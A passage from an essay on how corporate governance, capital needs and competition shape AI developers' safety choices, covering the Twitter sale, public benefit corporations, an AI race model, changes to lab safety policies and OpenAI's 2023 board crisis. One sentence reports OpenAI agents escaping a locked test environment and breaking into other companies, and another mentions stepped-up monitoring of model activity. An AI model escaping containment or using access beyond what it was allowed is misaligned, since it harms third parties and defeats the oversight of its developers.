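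Technology shares then fell and Musk tried to withdraw. Twitter sued to make him pay the full price, and he completed the purchase on 27 October. The board had bargained for the right to enforce the deal this way, but Bebchuk and colleagues found no sign that it had bargained to protect the company's social commitments, or even asked Musk for informal assurances about them. A week after the purchase, Musk dismissed 3,700 of the 7,500 employees. Paying each of them an extra $50,000 would have cost 1.8 per cent of the premium the other shareholders received. Four top executives gained about $215 million from the sale, and the outside directors about $93 million.

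Experts disagree about whether Twitter's board could have refused Musk's offer. The Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis told Ortutay that the offer was so far above the advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached the directors' duties, even if they thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum. Bebchuk and colleagues argue that the board could lawfully have kept the poison pill and stayed independent. Under the Revlon rule, named after a 1986 case, Delaware directors must seek the best price for shareholders once they have decided to sell control. Until then, Twitter's board could have refused to sign any deal that did not protect employees.

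Bebchuk and colleagues are probably right about the law, but a board that turns down a 38 per cent premium can expect lawsuits and angry shareholders at the next board election. They also think the Twitter sale was typical. Two earlier studies by Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita covered more than 220 company sales and found that boards generally ignored everyone except shareholders and themselves. *Stakeholder Amnesia in M&A Deals* (Petrucci and Subramanian, 2024) describes this behaviour as a kind of forgetting and argues that boards should do better. Bebchuk and colleagues would rely on laws instead, because they don't expect directors to change when they have little to gain from it.

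The sale also casts doubt on Hart and Zingales's hope that voting would let shareholders act on their consciences. Twitter's shareholders voted, and 98.6 per cent approved. Many may have thought that Musk would do no harm, or even improve the site. Others held their shares through funds that vote for the highest price. But the vote gives little reason to expect shareholders to turn down a large premium for the public's sake.

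### What would change for a public benefit corporation

If Twitter had been a PBC, its directors would have had a duty to consider more than the price. It was unclear how a court would apply that duty to a takeover until July 2026, when the Delaware Court of Chancery first addressed the question in *Drakes Landing*. The court held that PBC directors who sell control of the company do not have to aim only for the best price (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*).

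The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. It was about to fall below the cash balance its lenders required. Two of those lenders offered new money on terms that let them convert their debt into shares at $2.25 each, although investors had paid $15.50 in 2021. The deal could raise their stake from about 25 per cent to about 85 per cent. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026) notes that holders of more than half of the stock objected and demanded a vote, which the company never held. Some shareholders sued, and the court dismissed the case. PBC directors are protected if they inform themselves, have no personal interest in the decision and avoid a choice that no sensible person would make.

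The same protection would cover a board that refused a rich bidder for the sake of its mission. A PBC in Twitter's position could therefore have rejected $54.20 a share with less legal risk, but it could also have accepted if its directors had considered the public purpose and had no conflict of interest. The court left open whether judges should examine such sales more closely, and a higher court may still disagree with the ruling. PBC status is also fairly easy to drop because Delaware abolished its supermajority vote requirement in 2020, so a buyer with most of the votes could usually turn the company back into an ordinary one.

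### How founders can defend a clean company

Hart and Zingales suggest several defences for a founder who is about to sell shares and wants the company to stay clean. The most direct is writing the clean policy into the charter. But no lawyer can foresee every future decision, and a court might not hold the company to an old clause if enough shareholders wanted to change it. A broader mission statement can cover unforeseen decisions but is harder to enforce. Judges already defer to directors on profit, even though it is easier to measure than ethics, so Hart and Zingales doubted in 2017 that the benefit corporation would succeed.

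Founders can also make it harder to replace the board. On a staggered board, only some seats come up for election each year, so a bidder cannot quickly win a majority. Giving some shares more votes than others makes the board even harder to replace, although Hart and Zingales warn that companies with unequal votes have governance problems of their own.

Another defence is a board that chooses its own successors, like the board of a charitable foundation. Hart and Zingales think this usually works well for charities, which mostly decide where money should go, so the directors' values matter more than their business skill. A company also has to compete, and a board that nobody can remove may keep incompetent managers in place. Hart and Zingales are more interested in cases where a foundation owns a large block of a company's shares, as the Carlsberg Foundation does with the brewer Carlsberg.

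These defences lower the price a founder can get for the company. If investors believe it will stay clean, they will pay only π_clean, or $5 billion instead of $6.5 billion in the illustrative example. A founder who cares about strangers may accept the lower price, but one who needs the money for computing may not.

Most of these measures take power away from shareholders. Hart and Zingales would instead let shareholders vote directly on important social questions, and their 2022 paper shows why small holdings might help. Suppose it costs Costco $120 to stop using antibiotics, and the public gains $180. With three equal owners, each loses $40 and votes to stop only if λ, the weight they give to other people's welfare, is above 0.4. With a hundred owners, each loses $1.20, and a λ of about 0.02 is enough. Having many small owners makes a harmful takeover easier, but it also means each owner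 loses less when a vote favors the public.

Shareholders sometimes vote for social goals. In 2021, 81 per cent of DuPont's shareholders backed a proposal on plastic pollution, and 64 per cent of ExxonMobil's backed one on climate lobbying. Both were mainly requests for information, which cost a company much less than giving up a profitable product. Most people own their shares through funds. The fund manager BlackRock has begun to let large clients cast their own votes, but individual savers can't study every proposal at hundreds of companies. Hart and Zingales have suggested funds that commit in advance to how they will vote on particular issues.

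### How much of this applies to AI companies

Hostile takeovers do not seriously threaten the leading AI developers. OpenAI is still private, and founders can outvote any bidder at the other four. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that superstakeholders such as key employees and suppliers pose the greater danger, which Hart and Zingales miss in their account of public companies with many small shareholders.

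Founder control also does less to protect a mission than the example with ten owners might suggest. If one person with the same λ of 0.1 owned the whole company, she would sell, because she would gain $1 billion and feel a moral cost of $500 million. If she had the deciding vote but only 20 per cent of the shares, she would refuse, because she would gain only $200 million. On these numbers, the best person to decide has a lot of power and little money at stake. That is an argument for mission guardians with no shares, for whom even a very small λ would be enough. Separating power from money doesn't help, however, if the person in control cares nothing for outsiders or does not believe in the danger, and a founder's control ends when she sells, retires or dies.

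Anthropic's new shareholders have almost no say in its decisions, so on Hart and Zingales's account they would feel little responsibility for them, and would pay for expected profits and ignore the risk to everyone else. Scrupulous investors could refuse to buy, but others would take their place and the price would barely change. Shareholder voting cannot help much where the founders can outvote everyone else.

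The drift also remains hard to reverse. Suppose an AI developer drops an expensive safety test and the company's value rises by $10 billion. Anyone who wanted to buy the company and restore the test would have to pay the extra $10 billion and then lose it. A founder who already controls the company could restore the test without buying anything, but their own shares would still lose value.

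## How the need for money and the fear of rivals speed AI companies up

Even a founder who doesn't care what her shares are worth has to pay for computing. The most advanced AI models run on data centres full of specialised chips, which a young company cannot afford from its earnings. It needs investors this year and again next year, so it has to keep looking like the company that will win. Tallarita's claim that capital flows to the faster developer rests on this need for investors.

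### How a lead turns into money and money into a lead

Better models need more computing, both because they are bigger and because researchers need it to run experiments. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe most progress as incremental: researchers enlarge something, see what breaks, fix it and try again. The amount of computing they have determines how many of these experiments they can run at once. Computing matters more as AI takes over the coding and the experiments, because the supply of human researchers then limits progress less.

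AI companies have committed to spending very large sums on computing. Anthropic has commitments of more than $900 billion, including roughly $450 billion of data-centre contracts up to 2030, according to *Anthropic IPO Raises $107B at $1.5T Valuation* (Blake, 2026). Sam Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion in October 2025. If Anthropic's data-centre contracts fell due evenly over four years, they would cost about $28 billion a quarter, compared with its revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

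Developers therefore turn to outside capital, and in 2026 they raised it on a scale that stock markets had not seen before.

| Company | Date | Money raised or sought |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | $65 billion privately, at a value of about $965 billion |
| Google | June 2026 | Plan to raise $80 billion for AI computing |
| SpaceX (with xAI) | June 2026 | $75 billion share listing |
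| Anthropic | November 2026 | $81.3 billion share listing and $26 billion private placement, at a value of about $1.5 trillion |

Investors put money into the company that appeared to be ahead. Particle News reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from roughly $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the end of May, and the $65 billion came in that same spring. In November the company planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, but it sold 980 million at $83 (Ya Libnan, *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering*, 2026). By the close of the first day's trading it was worth about $1.75 trillion (The Straits Times, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026).

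The higher a company's valuation, the smaller the share of itself it must sell to fund a new data centre. A company worth $1.5 trillion can raise $100 billion by selling about 7 per cent of itself. If its value halves, it must sell about 13 per cent to raise the same amount. A developer whose valuation drops because it has fallen behind must therefore sell more of itself to catch up, and investors may decide that it never will.

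This last part of the loop has the least evidence. None of the leading developers has yet run out of money by falling behind, and Google and Meta can draw on large advertising businesses. But leads look fragile. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX in June and warned that Google's $80 billion could soon change that.

Anthropic could probably afford a pause now. It had $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's count before the listing, which brought in another $107 billion. At the rates above, data-centre bills would exceed revenue by about $11 billion a quarter, so a six-month delay with no growth would use up about $23 billion, plus wages and other costs. Blake reports a net loss of $80 billion for the first half of 2026, but most of that was probably an accounting charge, since a company that had spent so much cash would be unlikely to have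 $131 billion left. Anthropic could lose customers, share value and ground to rivals long before a pause put it at risk of insolvency.

### Suppliers with a stake in their customers

Developers raise some of their money from the same companies they will spend it with. Google, for example, sells computing to Anthropic and took part in November's private placement (Radar Digital, *Anthropic surpasses SpaceX with record IPO of US$ 81.3 billion*, 2026). The table's data on computing contracts come from the investment firm InterCapital, and its data on Amazon's investments come from Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

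| Supplier | Computing for Anthropic | Other interest in the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | Up to 5 gigawatts, on Amazon's own chips | $8 billion invested through notes that convert into shares, an option to invest $5 billion more, and a credit line |
| Google and Broadcom | About 3.5 gigawatts of Google's chips, which Broadcom designs and supplies, from 2027 to 2031 | Google's shareholding; Broadcom's support for a chip lease |
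| SpaceX | $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 | Owns a competing developer, xAI |

These arrangements reward growth. When Anthropic buys more computing from Google, Google earns money from the sale, and its shares in Anthropic gain value if the computing produces a better model. Amazon's credit line becomes available as Amazon delivers computing, so a developer that wanted less computing would presumably also get less credit.

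Broadcom's interest is less direct. The newsletter Augment Pulse described a debt deal of roughly $36 billion in which a separate company would buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom would bear some of the loss if the chips were worth less than the lenders expected, so it has a reason to want demand for AI computing to stay strong for years.

SpaceX could put the most abrupt pressure on Anthropic, because either side can end their contract with 90 days' notice. But by ending it, SpaceX would give up as much as $45 billion over the full term. Google's stake might even soften its rivalry with Anthropic, since Google's shareholders get some of the profit if Anthropic wins. OpenAI's investors have applied pressure more openly, by making part of a 2025 investment conditional on a restructuring.

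### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects safety when n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). A team's score is its skill level minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

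In a model of an AI race, each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If only the winner makes money, an investor with all her money in one company has an e of 1, because her shares become worthless whether a rival wins or her own company causes a disaster.

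Suppose two teams have μ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows its own skill or the other's. Both start at a safety level of 0.8, so each has an even chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8 to the team, so this raises its expected payoff by about 0.008. The cut also adds one percentage point to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The team cuts its safety because the gain is larger than the loss.

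The other team does the same sum and cuts too. They go on until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, at s = 0.5, where the winner causes a disaster half the time. Each team still has an even chance of winning, so both have taken on the danger for nothing. In general, when nobody knows anyone's skill, the teams settle at

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

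| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams raise the risk in every row of the table. Extra teams can lower it only in a case outside the table, where each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than risk-taking. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five. This is because only unskilled teams take risks in that case, and an unskilled team is less likely to beat four rivals than to beat one.

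Information about skill does harm because a team that knows it is weak has little to lose by dropping its precautions. When everyone's skill is public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader that is barely ahead takes hardly any precautions. AI developers are probably closest to the public case, because they publish test scores and let anyone try their products.

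The model has only one race, one winner and one chance of disaster. Real developers release several AI models a year, the runners-up earn billions, and customers pay for some kinds of safety, all of which should ease the pressure. But the model also treats each team's skill as fixed, while a real developer can use this year's lead to buy next year's computing power, which makes a small lead more valuable than it is in the model. The percentages are therefore not forecasts, but the direction of each effect seems plausible.

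### Safety policies that depend on competitors

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the company's own set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model with "High" capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes and needs safeguards even during development.

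OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) added a clause saying that the company may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause.

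The conditions are real limits, especially the public admission, which would make quietly relaxing standards a breach. But if every developer adopted the same clause, one careless company could release a dangerous system, and all the others could then lower their standards to just above that company's.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped the commitment to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. The policy had required a pause if the company couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told TIME it made little sense to make "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead" (Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*). The board approved the change unanimously. Semafor quotes a board member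 who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of its industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix sets out when Anthropic will delay. The two binding cases concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of its researchers and engineers or double the pace of AI progress.

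In the first case, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and Anthropic will delay until it is at least as careful as they are. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

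Anthropic's firm commitments don't cover a close race in which at least one rival is careless. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader takes the fewest precautions when the race is close, so the commitments stop applying roughly where the danger is greatest. Anthropic did write that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. It also requires its board and its trust, rather than just the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy, to approve any decision that relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose the same risk anyway.

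When Anthropic announced the rewrite, it blamed competition, but also tests that could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold and a political climate hostile to regulation. It added that some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company, citing a RAND report that called the strictest level of security "currently not possible". These are respectable reasons for changing a policy. But Anthropic gave up the promise because it expected to need the freedom later, and it acknowledged in the new text that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others carry on without strong protections, "has not yet arisen".

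Even without pressure from a rival, a safety promise can fail when safety and product teams compete for scarce computing. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the computing it had secured by then, over four years, to a new "Superalignment" team that would study how to control AI systems smarter than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get computing and that safety had taken second place to products. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received the promised share.

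### Cases in which developers held back

Developers have also given up sales to reduce risk. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had learned to find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)). Anthropic withheld the model from general sale and gave a version called Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first. Within weeks, the model had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities.

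The restriction lasted about two months. On 9 June Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, according to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. The restriction's cost to Anthropic is hard to judge, because the company gave up sales of its best product but may not have had much more to sell, as customers already wanted more computing than it could supply. Its valuation reached $965 billion while the restriction was in force.

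Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer in a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and any competitor with looser terms could take the work. Yet investors put $65 billion into Anthropic only three months later, which suggests that they don't always penalize a company for restraint.

Both cases concern what people may do with a finished model. Neither stopped Anthropic from training the next one, and it dropped its promise to pause in the same month that it resisted the Pentagon. This roughly fits the race argument, because turning away a customer costs a company revenue, but if it halts training, its rivals can overtake it.

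OpenAI is a better test of whether a company will slow its research. In July 2026 its AI agents escaped from a locked test environment and broke into at least two other companies, and in August it found that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also began to monitor far more of its models' activity, which added roughly 20 per cent to the computing that the monitored activity used.

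OpenAI did this while preparing to sell shares, days after Anthropic had argued in a 186-page report that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). In an October review of Anthropic's risk assessment, the evaluation group METR tended to agree that the danger was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough.

OpenAI's pause shows that a leading developer can slow down alone, at least briefly and after a bad accident. The risk of losing staff may have contributed to the pause as much as the safety policy did. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. Freedman also expected market pressure to affect how long such efforts last. A version of Astra was publicly available before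 the end of the year.

### Whether a careful company has to keep up

Anthropic defends staying in the race on the grounds that dropping out would make things worse. It argues in its policy that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose the ability to do safety research. A company at the frontier can study the most capable models, and governments and rivals listen to it.

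Some evidence suggests that a cautious company can influence others. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and California, New York and the European Union later began to require such frameworks. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". But when a company with a reputation for caution removes a promise to pause, others could weaken their commitments too.

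Every competitor can offer the same defence. Each developer can believe that it is the responsible one and that its absence would leave the field to worse people. If they all act on that belief, nobody slows down, and each company that joined to be careful becomes one more fast competitor. In the two-team example, adding a third team with the same motives raises the risk from 50 to 67 per cent. To justify taking part, a company would have to show that it is more careful than the others and that it isn't making them go faster.

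The model can also be used to test the claim that restraint by one company achieves little. Armstrong and colleagues do not consider a team that binds itself in advance, but their assumptions are easy to extend. Suppose one of the two teams publicly commits to full safety, and the other believes it. The second team can then cut fewer corners and still win, so its best choice is a safety level of about 0.82. It wins two races in three. The overall risk of disaster falls from 50 per cent to about 12 per cent. Even the team that bound itself does better than before, because winning a third of races safely is worth more to it than winning half of them dangerously.

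If the rival takes no precautions whatever happens, a team that commits to full safety will always lose, and disaster is certain. By cutting its own safety to one third, the team could win about two races in nine. That is the right choice here, but it would only lower the overall risk of disaster to 93 per cent.

The case for keeping up therefore depends on whether rivals also fear a catastrophe. If they do, a firm and visible commitment by one company could let the others slow down. Many evidently do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that racing "at all costs seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes" (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)). But rivals have to believe the commitment, and they have little reason to if the company can rewrite its policy whenever competition gets tougher.

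In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary. They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any one developer from slowing down by itself. The signatories include Dario Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic endorsed the statement as a company, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

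Anthropic had already set out its position in *When AI builds itself*. Favaro and Clark think slowing down would probably be good if it worked, and they expect that Anthropic would slow or pause if the other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. They argue that one company could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change who is in front. A useful pause would need well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with agreement on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides.

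The developers would also have to check on each other, which is harder than it was with nuclear weapons. Favaro and Clark point out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, that the chips have many other uses, and that whoever secretly carried on could take the lead. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, knowing how capable a rival is makes the race more dangerous. A developer would lose its reason to race if it knew that its rival had stopped, but neither the developer nor its board can yet get that assurance from a competitor.

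## How staff and Microsoft overruled OpenAI's board in 2023

A board that wants to slow its company down has to worry about its own staff as well as its rivals. In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit used their strongest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days they gave way to employees and Microsoft, a supplier, though neither had a vote. Much of the detail comes from sworn evidence in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, against Altman, OpenAI and Microsoft. A jury in Oakland, California, heard the case in spring 2026.

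### What the board could do in law

OpenAI's investors and employees held stakes in a for-profit company that the nonprofit controlled. They could not elect or remove the nonprofit's directors, who had no duty to raise profits. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites a partnership agreement that put the charitable purpose ahead of "maximizing profits for the other participants".

Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, in 2019, gave it approval rights over changes to OpenAI's structure, payments to partners and any merger, according to GeekWire's review of more than 200 court documents. By 2023, Microsoft had invested or promised about $13 billion. But it had no seat on the board, and the directors replaced the chief executive without consulting it.

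The board had six members. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, ran the business, and Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist. The other three were independent: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* of October 2025, Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, but it was not feasible until several other directors left and the majority was no longer "obviously friendly with Sam". The board always had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive, but for most of that year there were not enough votes to do it.

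The independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

### The five days

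On the evening of Thursday 16 November, the directors told Murati that she would become interim chief executive the next day. On Friday she phoned Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman he was being removed. The four directors other than Altman and Brockman had voted unanimously to remove him. They said publicly that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered the board's work (TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*), but they gave no example. The directors removed Brockman as chairman and expected him to stay on as president, according to TelecomTV's *OpenAI announces leadership transition*. He resigned within hours, as did the head of research, Jakub Pachocki, and a few others.

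On Saturday morning Nadella texted Altman that he had "one idea", and by evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., where Altman and anyone who followed him could work. GeekWire reports that Microsoft put the cost of taking in OpenAI's staff at roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested shares. That is an average of about $32 million for each of OpenAI's 770 employees, although the actual amounts would have been very unequal.

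Sutskever testified that OpenAI's directors held a call that weekend with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership of OpenAI. He opposed the idea and the other directors were more open to it, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks soon ended.

On Sunday the board replaced Murati, who wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Shear threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing (*The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*). That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues.

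By Monday nearly all of OpenAI's staff had signed a letter threatening to go to Microsoft unless the board quit. The Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter, in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, put the number at 700 of 770. Sutskever also signed the letter.

On Tuesday 21 November, Altman negotiated his return with the directors while texting Microsoft about who should replace them. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. According to GeekWire, he testified that both had ties to Microsoft's competitors. He also testified that Altman and other insiders had asked for his opinion, and that the board could have ignored it. One person he suggested, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, later joined the board.

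Altman finally proposed a three-person board that kept D'Angelo and added Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. He asked the Microsoft executives, "can you guys live with it?" OpenAI announced the deal that night, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

In return, the old directors got Altman to come back without a board seat and accept an investigation into his dismissal. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought it "too risky" to leave Altman's future to Summers. Altman regained his seat in March 2024, after the investigation.

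### Why standing firm would have achieved little

Nobody could have forced the directors to resign. They could have kept Shear, let the staff leave and remained in full legal control of OpenAI. The table compares what the board chose with that outcome, assuming most of the staff had carried out their threat.

| | The board stands firm and the staff leave | The board reinstates Altman |
| --- | --- | --- |
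| Who leads the research team | Altman, at Microsoft | Altman, at OpenAI |
| Who can stop the team from releasing an unsafe model | Microsoft's directors, whom its shareholders elect | The nonprofit's new directors |
| What the nonprofit controls | The name, the charter and the existing models, with few people to work on them | A working company |

Microsoft already held a licence to OpenAI's technology, so it would not have had to start from scratch. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI’s Core Team*, written during the crisis, estimated that moving to Microsoft might delay the team's work by only four to six months. Altman and Brockman had also considered founding a new company, which SemiAnalysis thought would have delayed them by more than a year.

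Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner replied, in effect, that it would be consistent. Many people held this remark against the board. If a company is building something dangerous and its collapse would slow the work, a director whose duty is to humanity might reasonably accept the collapse. But Microsoft's offer meant that the work would continue almost without a break, with no nonprofit in charge of it.

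Made-up numbers can illustrate how much the offer changed the board's choice. Suppose a safety-minded director scores each outcome by how well it serves the mission. Keeping both the staff and a new chief executive scores 100, and taking Altman back under a new board scores 40. If the staff scatter and lose a year or more, the score is 50, because the race has at least slowed. Standing firm is then the better choice whatever the staff do, since 100 and 50 are both higher than 40.

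Standing firm scores 100 if the staff stay and, once Microsoft has offered to hire them all, 0 if they leave. Surrender scores 40, so standing firm has the higher expected score only if the chance that the staff leave is below 60 per cent. A director who put that chance at 90 per cent would score standing firm at 10.

Toner's testimony fits this reasoning. She said that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus" about how best to pursue the mission, made the employees' threat to leave much more credible, and gave Altman more leverage (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*).

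The staff may still have been bluffing. Signing a letter was easy, and leaving could have made their OpenAI shares worthless. But the directors had to guess how many would go, and losing far fewer than 700 could have crippled the company. Sutskever testified that he changed sides because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. He called it "a Hail Mary", meaning a desperate last attempt (Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026)).

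In March 2024 Microsoft used the same method with another AI company, Inflection, hiring much of its team without buying the company. The technology writer Siegler traces that deal to Microsoft's plan for OpenAI and notes that most of Microsoft's rivals have since copied it.

### The theory of superstakeholders

*Amoral Drift* offers a general explanation for the board's defeat. A young AI company cannot pay for scarce researchers and computing power entirely in cash, and banks rarely lend to companies with such uncertain prospects. It therefore pays partly in equity, a share of the profits it hopes to make later, so those it depends on most become part-owners, or superstakeholders.

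Equity also changes how much risk employees want the company to take. Suppose a hasty launch has an even chance of tripling the company's value or ruining it. An employee who receives only a salary gains nothing if the launch succeeds and may lose her job if it fails, so she would rather wait. A colleague with $2 million of shares can expect them to be worth $3 million on average if the launch goes ahead. He would lose his shares if the company failed, but a skilled AI researcher can find another job quickly.

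When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, employees were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at more than $80 billion. *Amoral Drift* reports that outside investors then began to pull out of buying employees' shares and considered marking the equity down to zero. The investment firm Thrive Capital bought the shares in February 2024, with Altman back in charge. The company had been valued at $29 billion a year earlier. The chapter describes the gain to employees as nearly 300 per cent, but a rise from $29 billion to $80 billion is about 176 per cent, which turns a $1 million stake into about $2.8 million.

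Microsoft was OpenAI's investor, supplier and licensee. In planning documents from early 2023, it aimed for a $92 billion return on its $13 billion investment (Bloomberg, *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment*, 2026). *Amoral Drift* reports that much of the investment was probably credits for Microsoft's own computing services. Months before the crisis, Altman had told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers. Microsoft's share price also fell on the news of Altman's dismissal, so Nadella had to reassure its shareholders.

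This dependence had already shaped the business. Murati wrote in her notes that the goal people at OpenAI mentioned most in 2022 was reaching $100 million in revenue. She testified that Altman told her this was important for keeping Microsoft's investments coming. After ChatGPT's success, Nadella asked Altman when OpenAI would start charging for it and advised that "sooner is best".

OpenAI's founders had protected the board against shareholders' votes and lawsuits, but that protection doesn't stop staff or suppliers from leaving. A dissatisfied shareholder can only sell to someone else, so the company keeps the money it raised. But the company loses a researcher's skills when she leaves, and it loses access to a supplier's computers when the supplier ends its contract.

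*Amoral Drift* suggests that the board's independence may have made things worse. Venture capitalists often sit on the boards of young companies and stay close to the managers, so they would probably have warned the other directors about the share sale and Microsoft's likely reaction. OpenAI's nonprofit board had nobody in that role. Taylor told reporters in 2024 that the directors had acted in good faith but "didn't anticipate some of the instability", according to O'Brien and Hadero.

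Distance from the business can't fully explain this misjudgement, though. Sutskever worked at OpenAI every day, and he testified that he had not expected the employees to "feel strongly either way".

Sutskever's actions also fit poorly with the part of the theory that links equity to a desire for profit. He was a superstakeholder, and in May 2026 he estimated his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026)). Yet he wrote the memo, voted for the dismissal, and testified that he was not worried that weekend about losing his equity. Large stakes may still push most people towards profit.

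### What the dispute was about

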